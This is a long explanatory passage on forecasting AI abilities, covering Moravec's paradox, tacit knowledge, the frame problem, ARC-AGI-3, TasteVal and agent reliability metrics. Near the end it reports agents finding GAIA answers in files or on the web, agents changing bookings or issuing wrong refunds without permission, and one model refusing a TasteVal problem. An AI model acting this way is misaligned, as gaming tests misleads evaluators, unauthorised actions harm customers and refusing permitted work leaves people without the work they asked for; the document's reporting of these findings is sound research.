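A benchmark fixes the mix of questions in advance, so it cannot show that people give different models different work. A user who can check the answers may well prefer the stronger model even if it is less accurate, because it can do calculus that the weaker one can't.

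The researchers then tested eight real models, using BERT to estimate what people would believe about each. Their score rewards confidence in a model's right answers and doubt about its wrong ones. For a user who would rely on a model whenever its chance of being right seemed above 50%, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. For a user who required 99% confidence because mistakes would be serious, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when the stakes are high.

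That conclusion rests on small differences. GPT-4 still had the best score when the user demanded 90% confidence, and lost its lead only at stricter levels. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that a model got wrong. All eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392, which implies that people would have given each model roughly a 60% chance of being right on the questions it failed. This overconfidence in every model is much larger than the gap between large and small models. Participants had also seen just one other answer. The models are now several generations old, and Vafa and colleagues expect people's generalisations to change as they learn more about what language models can do.

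The study compares these judgements to the way people assess one another's expertise from a few exchanges. It did not test whether people judge each other more accurately than they judge models, but there are good reasons to expect that they do. Human abilities tend to come in familiar combinations, because people have similar brains and bodies and schools teach subjects in a similar order. Someone who can solve a problem in university physics almost certainly learned arithmetic first. A language model's training need not follow that order, so its abilities can come in unfamiliar combinations. Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, correctly answered an economics question about income and saving but failed a sum involving small whole numbers. It also worked out where players stood after swapping positions in a football match, then failed an almost identical puzzle that few people who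 could solve the first would get wrong.

### First steps that led somewhere

Progress in machine translation is also the best evidence against Bar-Hillel's view. Bar-Hillel called high-quality automatic translation unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether", and Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that its quality would "never approach" that of qualified translators. By 2021, Mitchell listed machine translation among the major advances of deep neural networks and counted translating between hundreds of languages among the tasks that had proved relatively easy for machines. An agent that can read a lease and bargain with customers also has to resolve ambiguities like "pen" all the time.

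Bar-Hillel was right about the near future. In 1966, as Dreyfus recounts, a US government report found no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation. But Bar-Hillel had no good grounds for saying "never". He committed the first-step fallacy in reverse, concluding that nobody would find a workable way to give a machine everyday knowledge because he knew of none.

It is less clear whether the early translation programs were a first step. Engineers reached modern translation by training neural networks on huge collections of text, not by adding more rules and dictionary entries to the early programs. The networks picked up much of the knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought someone would have to write down. Someone who predicted in 1955 that machines would one day translate well was right, but would have been wrong to expect the programs of that time to get there with more of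 the same work. Dreyfus was more careful than Bar-Hillel on this point. In 1998 he allowed that conversation with computers in ordinary language was possible in principle, and doubted only that "current techniques" would achieve it.

Neural networks are a better example of a first step that led to further progress. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected Frank Rosenblatt's "perceptron", a simple ancestor of today's networks, to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. Mitchell cites the report as an example of overconfidence, which is a fair criticism of it as a near-term forecast, but descendants of the perceptron now talk and write. According to Brooks, it took thirty years to get from backpropagation, a method for training such networks, to deep learning, and many researchers were sure the method had no future. He says they were wrong, but that it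 would not have been surprising if they had been right.

A more recent case counts against Mitchell's use of the fallacy. Her examples include a description of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, as a "step toward general intelligence". Five years later, agents based on newer language models were hiring staff and running shops, and OpenAI's models were proving theorems. The people who described GPT-3 that way had weak evidence, but their expectation has held up well.

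Such cases do not show how often a first step leads to further progress, because people pay less attention to first steps that led nowhere. The "expert systems" of the 1980s, which followed rules written by human specialists, also raised great hopes. Mitchell explains that they proved brittle because the specialists relied on common sense that they had not put into the rules. An argument that commits the first-step fallacy is weak, but its conclusion may still be true.

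### What would make the inference sound

Bayes' rule gives a way of working out how much a success should count. Let G be the hypothesis that a system has a general ability, and let E be a success that someone has observed. Then

odds of G after E = odds of G before E × P(E | G) / P(E | not G).

A success is weak evidence of general ability if a specialised system would probably have succeeded too. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has general ability (odds of 1 to 9), and that a general system would win a chess match with probability 0.9 and a specialised one with probability 0.6. A win multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the probability of general ability from 10% to only about 14%.

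Suppose instead that the system succeeds at six very different tasks that nobody specially prepared it for. A general system would succeed at each with probability 0.9, and a specialised one with probability 0.3. If the results are independent, the six successes raise the odds that the system is general by a factor of 3⁶ = 729, from 1:9 to 81:1, or a probability of about 99%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why variety matters. If the same shortcut works on all six tasks, the results are not independent, and six successes are little better evidence than one.

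Evidence of general ability today does not show what systems will be able to do soon. To predict that, a forecaster needs a trend, ideally steady improvement on varied tasks over several generations of systems. The tasks have to include hard ones from the start. Researchers in the 1950s could have drawn a rising curve of correctly translated words without making any progress on sentences like "The box was in the pen," where "pen" means a playpen. Evaluators should also choose the tasks before seeing the results, so that developers cannot pick the ones that went well.

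Knowing what produces the improvement also helps. Success on one task gives little reason to expect success on the next if each needs its own hand-made method. There is more reason to expect further progress when one method keeps improving on many tasks as engineers add data and computing power, at least while they can keep adding them. A forecaster can check this reasoning by using results up to a certain date to predict later ones, including those on new kinds of task.

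Success at one kind of task can be weak evidence of ability at another. The theorems that OpenAI's models proved in 2026 are a good reason to expect more theorems, but a much weaker reason to expect the same models to order the right amount of bread for a café, where no program can check the order in advance.

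## Tasks that people find easy and machines find hard

A machine that can prove a theorem may still be bad at ordering bread for a café. This surprises people, because most of them could learn to order the bread within a few weeks but could never prove the theorem. They predict what a machine will manage next from what they find difficult themselves, and they are often wrong. Moravec's paradox, tacit knowledge and the frame problem are well-known attempts to explain this mismatch by features of the task. Some cognitive scientists go further and argue that no machine-learning method can produce a human-like mind in a realistic amount of time.

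### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that engineers could fairly easily make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but struggled to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in seeing and moving about. In chess, for example, it is easier to write software that beats a grandmaster than to build a robot that can move the pieces.

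Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been sensing and moving for up to a billion years, so natural selection has had time to refine the parts of the brain responsible. These parts work so well that people don't notice the effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec believed that it feels hard only because people have not yet mastered it. Engineers trying to reproduce human skills should therefore expect the oldest ones to take the longest.

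Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives a milder version of the paradox, in which a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly correlated with its difficulty for machines. By the 1950s computers could multiply ten-digit numbers, which few people can do in their heads, but software took until the 2010s to match people at drawing a box around each cat in a photograph, which anyone can do.

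In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A proper test would take a broad sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for machines, and plot the results. The sample would include tasks that are easy for both, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for machines.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
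|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Measuring how bright an image is; noughts and crosses | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting share prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

AI researchers rarely discuss tasks that are trivial for both people and machines, or tasks on which neither makes any progress. They are interested in football, which is hard for machines, because people's success shows that it is possible, and in web search, which is hard for people, because it is so useful. If researchers ignore the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, then whatever is easy for people will seem to be hard for machines, and vice versa.

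Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose each box contains 100 tasks, so that a task's difficulty for people gives no clue to its difficulty for machines. Researchers discuss all the tasks in the football and web-search boxes, but only 10 in each of the others. Among the tasks they discuss, the correlation between human and machine difficulty is

(10 × 10 − 100 × 100) / (110 × 110) ≈ −0.82.

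The researchers would see a strong pattern where none exists.

Narayanan calls the paradox "neither true nor useful". The argument about selection shows only that people have poor evidence for the paradox, not that it is false, and Narayanan has not tested a broad sample of tasks either. The argument also does not refute Erdil's version. In the invented example, the correlation across all 400 tasks is zero, so a forecaster who relied on human difficulty would still predict poorly.

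The evolutionary explanation has more serious problems. Narayanan suggests that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine can acquire without the older abilities it depends on. Moravec admired programs such as STRIPS, which could work out how to stack blocks, but such programs were reliable only in narrow domains with complete rules. They failed in open-ended settings, where reasoning needs common sense.

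The order in which machines acquired skills does not fit Moravec's evolutionary explanation well either. Language evolved much more recently than object recognition, yet computers became good at recognising objects around 2012, about a decade before they could hold a fluent conversation. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind the 2012 breakthrough by the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but they lacked fast enough chips, and when those would arrive had nothing to do with evolution.

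### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." A person can pick out a friend's face from thousands of others without being able to explain how. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge.

An earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), has the example of a cyclist, who stays upright by steering into each fall. In modern notation, a bicycle that leans at an angle θ from the vertical and travels at speed v will balance on a curve of radius

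r = v² / (g tan θ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At half the speed, the curve has to be four times as tight. Cyclists follow this rule without having heard of it, and a person who memorised it would still fall off.

Tacit knowledge is a serious obstacle for programmers who write rules by hand, because they can include only what someone can state. It explains much of the trouble with the expert systems of the 1980s. In 2014 the economist David Autor named the difficulty "Polanyi's paradox" and used it to explain why computers had taken over bookkeeping but not cleaning or management. The idea also covers skills that Moravec's explanation does not, such as a radiologist's feeling that an X-ray looks wrong, which is tacit even though humans did not evolve to read X-rays.

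Machine learning offers a way around the obstacle. Suppose engineers want a program to recognise cats. They collect photographs x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and people label each one, giving the labels y₁, y₂, y₃. The program is a function f with millions of adjustable numbers w, and training changes w to reduce the total error

Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ),

where L measures how far the program's answer is from the label. The people who provide the labels have to know a cat when they see one, but they never have to explain how they do it. The engineers don't have to know either, and often cannot say afterwards what rule the program has learned.

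The best objection to treating tacit knowledge as a fixed barrier is that machines can learn tacit skills from people. But they can do so only if people leave a record when they use the skill. Writers leave text and programmers leave code, but a film of a barista shows where the hands go and not how hard they press.

Machines can also learn by trial and error if they get feedback on each attempt. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules determine who won. Narayanan suggests that legal reasoning may be harder for machines than chess because nothing can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately. On this view, a skill is hard for machines when it leaves few records and its results are difficult to score, whether or not people can explain how they do it.

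### The frame problem

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to make programs use logic to work out the results of their actions. Suppose a program has the rule that painting a box red makes it red. It cannot deduce from this rule that the box stays where it was. A programmer can add another rule, called a frame axiom:

If box x is at place p, then x is still at p after someone paints x.

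The program then needs similar rules for the box's weight, its contents and every other property that paint doesn't affect, and for every other action. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, it could need almost 100,000 rules, nearly all stating that a particular action leaves a particular property unchanged. The original frame problem is how to represent what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all.

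A natural remedy is to have the program assume that things stay the same unless there is evidence otherwise. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that this can go wrong. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a man. The program ought to conclude that the man dies, but it can also infer that the gun became unloaded during the wait and the man survives. Each version contains one exception to the rule that things stay the same, so the rule gives the program no basis for choosing the sensible one.

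Raymond Reiter published a better solution in 1991, which uses a single rule for each property:

A property holds after an action if and only if either the action makes it true, or it was already true and the action does not make it false.

The gun stays loaded because waiting is not one of the actions that unload guns. The program now needs about 1,000 rules instead of nearly 100,000. Logicians generally regard the original problem as solved when a designer can list everything that each action changes.

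The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated a wider problem with a story in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. R1 finds the key, sees the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this, but has not worked out that moving the wagon will also move the bomb.

R1's designers build a second robot, R1D1, which works out the consequences of its plans before it acts. R1D1 stands in front of the wagon and proves that pulling it out will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes while the robot is proving something about how often the wheels will turn. The designers decide that a robot has to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, and build R2D1 to do so. R2D1 sits outside the room and does nothing. When the designers shout at it to act, it replies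 that it is busy ignoring thousands of consequences it has found irrelevant, and the bomb goes off again.

R2D1 fails because it has to examine each consequence before dismissing it, which takes as long as R1D1's proofs. It would still fail with Reiter's rules, which would let it deduce correctly what happens to the bomb, the walls and the wheels but would not make it consider the bomb first. Bar-Hillel had seen a similar difficulty in machine translation when he asked how a machine could draw the right inference from its encyclopaedia at the moment a reader would.

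The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that human-level thinking requires a solution to the frame problem. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they involve, and treats Fodor's as a claim that the necessary computation may take too long. The frame problem is intractable in general, but as Guerzhoy notes, nobody claims that people always solve it exactly. A person in a hurry might make the same mistake as the robot in Daniel Dennett's example, which saves its battery by pulling out the wagon it sits on, even though a bomb is on the wagon too. To match people, a machine would only need to notice the important things about as often as they do.

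All three of Dennett's robots also reason by producing statements one at a time. A trained neural network doesn't have to list the colour of the walls and then reject it, because training has already adjusted how strongly each part of the input affects the result. A current language model would probably spot the bomb at once, but that would be weak evidence because philosophers have often retold the story in the kind of text such models learn from. A better test would use a situation nobody has written about.

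### An obstacle in principle

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that the gap between people and machines will not close in the foreseeable future. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation and that a human-like program could therefore exist, but say that finding one by machine learning is intractable. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³.

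In one thought experiment, an engineer, Dr Ingenia, works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as time allows from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the ways people behave in them. The examples contain no errors or bias, and she may use any learning method, including one not yet invented. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that behaves at least slightly like a person.

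Let B be the set of all possible behaviours, and let Bₛ be the ones a person might show in situation s. Dr Ingenia succeeds if

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n),

where n is the length of the longest description of a situation. If people might do any of 2 things out of a possible 20, a program that chose at random would be right 10% of the time, and A has to beat that by a small margin ε(n). Dr Ingenia doesn't even have to succeed every time, and needs only a probability δ(n) of finding such a program. Both ε(n) and δ(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

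The proof that this modest task is intractable uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives examples of inputs with yes-or-no labels and must decide whether some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions.

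Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for learning human behaviour. A solver could give that method the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours, run it several times, and test the best resulting program on fresh examples. If the program clearly beat a coin toss, the solver would answer "perfect", and otherwise "chance". This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since no fast solution exists, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr Ingenia's method doesn't exist either, a result they call the Ingenia Theorem.

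They conclude from it that AI systems, however much they improve, will be wrong "in exponentially many situations", and that anyone who thinks a system is very human-like has not tested it critically enough. They call existing systems "decoys".

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024), a reply to van Rooij and colleagues, questions the step in their proof where the solver hands over the examples. They introduce D as a record of human behaviour, but in the proof D can be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly, including the artificial ones in Perfect-vs-Chance. A method could learn human behaviour well and still be useless on those, so its failure there would prove nothing about whether human behaviour can be learned. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program can produce,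 and computer scientists had known something very similar since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a large collection of images. Every step of the mathematics stays the same, but the proof would then show that machines cannot learn to label those photographs, which they have done well since 2012. It would even show that they cannot learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

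Machines can learn these tasks because the data have structure and the learning methods suit that structure. Engineers call the assumptions built into a method its inductive bias. For instance, a convolutional network detects the same features in every part of an image, which works because a cat's position in the image doesn't change what it is. Human behaviour also has plenty of structure. Chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly follow the grammar of their language.

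Repairing the proof by Van Rooij and colleagues would require patterns in human behaviour that people can handle but no machine can learn, and nobody has proved that any exist. Trivial examples of unlearnable patterns don't meet this requirement, because people can't learn them either. For instance, if a person encrypts messages with a secret random key, neither a machine nor another person can learn to predict the result.

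Guerzhoy's objection succeeds, but it leaves open whether machines can learn human-level thinking in a reasonable time. Guerzhoy admits that nobody has proved they can. The later paper adds that physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures with human language, which would be an astonishing accident if producing them were intractable. This is a good reply to the claim that no physical process could produce such creatures in a feasible time, but a weaker one to van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution did not work by copying examples of human behaviour.

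Even a sound version of the theorem would matter less to people who use autonomous machines than to psychologists. Van Rooij and colleagues mainly want to stop researchers from using AI systems as models of the mind, which must be human-like. A café owner wants the right amount of bread and has no reason to care whether the agent chose it the way a person would.

### An unfamiliar game

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark comes close to testing whether a machine can work out what matters in a situation nobody has described to it. An agent faces a series of small, abstract, turn-based games without instructions, so it has to explore, guess the goal, work out what its actions do and plan how to win. The games avoid language and outside knowledge, relying only on "Core Knowledge", the basic ideas, such as those about objects, that people have from early childhood (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026).

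ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at least two participants independently beat each game in the benchmark, and that the organisers revised or removed any that proved too difficult. The tasks therefore belong in the "easy for people" half of Narayanan's table. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, they all seemed to belong in the "hard for machines" half as well. According to The Decoder, four leading models scored between 0% and 0.37%.

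Those scores slightly understated the models' ability, because the scoring method squares the ratio of human actions to the agent's actions. An agent that wins a level with ten times as many actions as the human baseline earns about 1% for it, not 10%. Still, the models were far behind people. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of only 0.43% and 0.18% for these two newer models.

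The gap closed within the year. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and R&D World reports that it used 51.7% fewer on average.

Astra's score depended heavily on its harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of only 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The 99.9% score came with a harness that also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Limited memory therefore accounted for much of the remaining gap, and it may also explain why the café agent lost track of its bread orders. OpenAI points out that the change was not specific to this benchmark.

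The result undermines the strong form of Moravec's paradox. Researchers had chosen the tasks because they were easy for people and hard for machines, but they stopped being hard for machines in less than a year, so a list of what machines cannot do now is a poor guide to what they will be unable to do next.

ARC Prize found that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, written in its own shorthand. Reiter's solution to the frame problem requires a designer to list what each action changes, and Astra compiled such lists for itself by experiment. But the games are small and deterministic, so an action has the same effect every time and few things can be relevant. ARC Prize gives this as one reason a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. A café's bread order, by contrast, might depend on the weather, a public holiday, a football match or a burst pipe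 next door, and no series of experiments would reveal every relevant factor.

The wider frame problem is therefore still a practical difficulty that grows with the number of things that might matter. Nothing in the 2026 results suggests that it sets an absolute limit. Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly reply that Astra did not behave like the human players, since it needed only about half as many moves. Their prediction that machines will differ from people may be right when the machine is better.

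### Choosing the next experiment

Scientists often say that they choose experiments by "taste", which students pick up by working beside an experienced researcher. Taste is a good example of tacit knowledge, which Polanyi wrote about. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this skill in AI research by giving models and human experts eight open-ended problems, such as choosing the data for training a language model, and comparing how efficiently they used their experiments.

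Good research taste is hard to separate from good programming, so Jaffe and Sherburn divided the work. The person or model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, within a limit of 120 hours overall. The people tested were 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

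The main measure is the compute multiplier, the ratio

computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach it.

If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is entirely above 1, but it is wide because there were only eight problems, one of which Opus 5.5 refused to attempt. An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert, mostly because experts are expensive to employ.

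This is strong evidence against the idea that a skill is beyond machines because nobody can write it down. The experts could not have listed the rules they used, and the model still beat them. The models may only have recombined what was already known. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model grade 540 of the models' final submissions for originality, and it found none with a truly new component. But it found none among the experts' submissions either. Most of the experts' submissions combined known components, 20% adjusted a known recipe, and 8% altered a component.

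TasteVal also measured how models perform with less feedback, which gives a clearer picture of what remains of the tacit-knowledge account. Normally a model could see how each attempt scored on a set of validation examples, which were similar to the hidden test examples that decided its final score. For four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the validation scores and did not reveal how they would calculate the final score. The multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never had to work without scores. Even so, one would expect such a drop if machines acquire tacit skills most easily where they get quick and accurate feedback.

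The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The best experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 seldom repeated an experiment to check its result.

Jaffe and Sherburn did not measure how well models choose problems worth solving, which may be the most important part of taste. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer. It tests whether a model can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using the preferences of experienced researchers as the answer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and the 77% that Anthropic estimates for another human researcher. Nobody carried out the proposals to compare the results, so the benchmark cannot show who was right, but a machine learning this kind of judgement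 would face the same lack of feedback.

### Robots in ordinary homes

Moravec originally contrasted thinking with moving, and neither ARC-AGI-3 nor TasteVal tests physical movement. The natural test is whether a general-purpose robot can do many different chores in homes that nobody has prepared for it. In January 2026 Narayanan still listed folding clothes and loading a dishwasher among the things people were waiting for robots to do. A few months earlier, 1X had begun taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household robot. For chores that NEO did not know, buyers could arrange for a 1X employee to guide it remotely. The agent in the Stockholm café managed the budget and the suppliers, but Andon Labs had it hire people to make the coffee.

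These examples fit Moravec's paradox, but they are weak evidence about what robots could do by the end of 2026. NEO's early customers were buying a product that the company expected to improve with use. A café may prefer human baristas because they are cheaper than a robot or because customers like them. Driverless taxis are a partial exception to the paradox, since driving requires a lot of perception and movement. But they needed more than fifteen years of testing on public roads, and they do only one job.

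Scarce training data and slow feedback explain the lag in robotics at least as well as evolution does. Language models learned from a vast stock of text that people had written for other reasons. Nobody had kept a similar record of how hard to grip a wet glass. A robot can practise, but each attempt takes real time and some attempts break the glass. Simulation is faster, but it can leave out details of friction and touch that matter in a kitchen.

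The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If household chores are hard because the skills they require took so long to evolve, robots should keep improving slowly. If the main problem is a shortage of data, progress could speed up once enough robots are at work to collect it, or once engineers find a way to learn from ordinary video. This is why Narayanan warns that the paradox gives people "false comfort" about robots. Computer vision was also a standard example of a skill that was hard for machines, until researchers had the chips to train networks on large collections of photographs.

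## Being able to do a task and doing it every time

A machine that has learned a skill may use it well one time and badly the next. Anyone who plans to let it work unsupervised needs to know how often it succeeds, and whether it fails on the same tasks each time or on different ones.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures, written pass@k and pass^k, help to separate capability from reliability. Pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts at a task, and pass^k is the probability that it succeeds in all k. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happens in the others, then

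pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time and tries a task eight times. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once (pass@8) is 1 − 0.4⁸, or about 99.9%. Its chance of succeeding all eight times (pass^8) is 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%.

Pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, is a useful measure for a programmer who can test every attempt, but an airline whose agent answers the same refund request from eight customers needs pass^8, the chance that all eight succeed, because each customer gets only one answer.

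An agent can also have an average success rate of 60% because it always succeeds on 60% of its tasks and always fails on the rest. Averaged over all tasks, its pass@8 and pass^8 are both 60%. Its owner can learn which tasks to give it, which is impossible with an agent that fails at random.

Real agents fall between these extremes. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, runs each agent about six times on each task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of all METR's data, which found that all runs of a task ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.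 An agent's pass^k therefore usually falls more slowly than the simple formula predicts.

### Twelve measures of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy, the share of tasks an agent gets right. The Princeton team studied how engineers in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car-making define reliability, found four recurring concerns, and devised twelve metrics to cover them.

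| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistency** | Do repeated runs agree? | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; resources used |
| **Robustness** | Does the agent cope with changed conditions? | Faulty tools; altered data formats; reworded instructions |
| **Predictability** | Does the agent know when it is likely to be wrong? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
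| **Safety** | How much harm do failures do? | How often the agent breaks rules; how serious the violations are |

The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent plays an airline's customer service representative, who can change bookings and issue refunds for simulated customers. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

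Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The team also gave it five rewordings of each task, made its tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as field names and date formats. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence. A separate language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules, for example by changing a booking without permission.

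For outcome consistency, let p̂ be the share of a task's five runs that succeed. The task's score is

(2p̂ − 1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Five successes or five failures give a score of 1. Four successes give (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give only 0.04. An earlier version of the formula wrongly gave zero to every task with mixed results, so the scores of 30% to 75% that the team first announced were too low. The corrected scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* run from 0.55 to 0.87.

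An agent that always fails gets a perfect score for consistency. The least accurate agent in the tracker solved 16.7% of its tasks but scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, above most of the others. Under the formula, an agent with that accuracy scores at least (2 × 0.167 − 1)², or about 0.44, however its successes are spread. The metric is therefore most informative for comparing agents of similar accuracy, although the team wanted metrics independent of accuracy.

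### What improved and what did not

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months while overall reliability improved only slightly. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and they report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

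The improvement in reliability looks small partly because of the scale. Overall reliability in the tracker ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80%. But even the lowest-scoring agent got 0.92 for robustness, which left little room to improve. Compared with that agent, the one with the highest reliability score had a 58% smaller gap to perfect reliability and a 70% smaller gap to perfect accuracy. Reliability still lags by this measure, but by much less than in the raw scores.

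Results also differed greatly between the metrics that make up the overall score. Most agents coped well with broken tools, for example by trying again, but some did noticeably worse when the team reworded the instructions. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from one run to the next, but in a different order. The computing resources they used also varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Recent models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

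The team found that recent models have also become noticeably better at estimating their overall chance of success. An agent is well calibrated if, among the tasks on which it claims 80% confidence, it succeeds about 80% of the time. Calibration scores in the tracker range from 0.36 to 0.93.

A user cannot tell from calibration alone which answers to check. Suppose two agents review code and each is right 70% of the time. The first always reports 70% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated, but a user cannot use its confidence to tell which reviews are wrong. The second reports 95% confidence when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. Its calibration is slightly worse, because it should have reported 100% and 0%, but a user can easily tell its right reviews from its wrong ones.

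Discrimination measures this ability. It is the probability that the agent reported more confidence in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The agent that always says 70% scores 0.5, and the other scores 1. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination:

1 − average of (c − y)²,

where c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. It gives the two code reviewers 0.79 and 0.97.

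Real agents are poor at discrimination, which means stating higher confidence on the tasks they solve than on the ones they fail. Their discrimination scores in the tracker range from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent, which solved 80% of its tasks, scored only 0.54. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Poor discrimination limits how far a company can use an agent's stated confidence to decide which cases a person should review.

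### Whether enough capability would make reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the two benchmarks they used cover only a small part of what agents do. They also used one harness per benchmark, and a different one might have changed the results, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The model that judged safety may have made mistakes. Where they could, they turned off the random variation that developers often allow in a model's output, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. While revising the study, they discovered that agents could find the answers to some GAIA tasks in a file or on the web, and blocked both routes. The study does not cover GPT-6 Astra or other models from the second half of 2026.

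A more fundamental objection is that sufficiently capable agents would be reliable anyway. An agent that is always right is also consistent, and its confidence scores would be accurate if they were always 100%. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers will keep designing harder ones. Until agents are perfect, two agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail.

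The reply is convincing for current agents, but the point about harder benchmarks is weaker. An airline's refund agent doesn't need to solve the hardest problems researchers can invent. If it becomes almost perfect at refunds, it will also handle them consistently, even while agents remain unreliable on research tasks.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think reliability would stop being a separate concern for high-stakes, unsupervised work somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there. They acknowledge that slow progress is relative, since a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They don't expect the trend to continue that way, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going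 from 90% to 99%.

### How small errors add up

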